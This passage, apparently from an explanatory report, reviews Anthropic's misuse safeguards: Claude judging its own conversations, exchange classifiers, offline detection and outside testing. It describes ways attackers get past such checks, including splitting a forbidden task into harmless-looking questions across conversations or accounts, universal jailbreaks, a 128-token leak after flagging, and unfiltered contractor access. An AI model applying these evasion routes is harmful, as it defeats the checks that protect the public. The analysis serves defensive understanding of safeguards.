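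Anthropic now also has Claude judge its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each answer. Claude then states whether the conversation involved a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computing because Claude has already processed the conversation.

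At a false positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so an attack that evades both doesn't count as a miss. Since June, the method has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, which is better evidence that it adds something.

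In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, O’Shei (2026) objects that a prompt which gets a model to give a harmful answer may also lead it to judge that answer acceptable. A separate classifier is at least trained differently, although an exchange classifier also takes the attacker's words as input. The objection would be serious if self-assessment replaced the other classifiers, but Anthropic uses it in addition to them.

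### When the answer doesn't reveal the harm

Checking the answer helps most when the information itself is dangerous. It helps less when an attacker asks a chatbot for a friendly note inviting employees to try a new sign-in page, because an honest IT department could make the same request and get the same answer. The harm comes from the malicious link the attacker adds afterwards, which never passes through the chatbot's classifiers.

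Dangerous information can also come in harmless pieces. Some participants in the 2025 programme broke a forbidden task into innocuous-looking questions. If every question and answer is harmless, a classifier that judges one exchange at a time will correctly pass them all. A classifier that also sees earlier exchanges could look for a pattern within a conversation, but an attacker can split the questions among several conversations, accounts, or companies' chatbots.

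Developers can look for such patterns afterwards. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards plan included more powerful classifiers that search for jailbreaks offline. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that a tool that detects misuse spread across many requests entered public beta in November. It is for business customers whose conversations Anthropic does not keep, and the data stays in the customer's own cloud.

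These searches can lead a company to close an account, but the attacker may already have the answers. They also produce false positives, because a chemistry student may ask as many related questions as someone planning an attack.

### Testing by the developer

Most of these results come from Anthropic, which built the classifiers, recruited the testers and decided what counted as a universal jailbreak. There has been some outside testing, although the following account of it also comes from Anthropic. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the two government institutes tested several versions of the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release and helped to find vulnerabilities.

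Cunningham and colleagues report that participants in their programme found no universal jailbreak that got fully detailed answers from the cascade of two exchange classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Thousands of hours of testing by one group can therefore miss attacks that a more skilled group finds.

Tests of a classifier can also miss failures in the software around it. In the 2025 programme, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to exploit an error that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

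In a larger failure, the classifiers never checked some conversations at all. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Anthropic's later review, in which Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, an attacker could probably have got this unfiltered access by taking a job with one of its contractors, without rewording or padding any requests.
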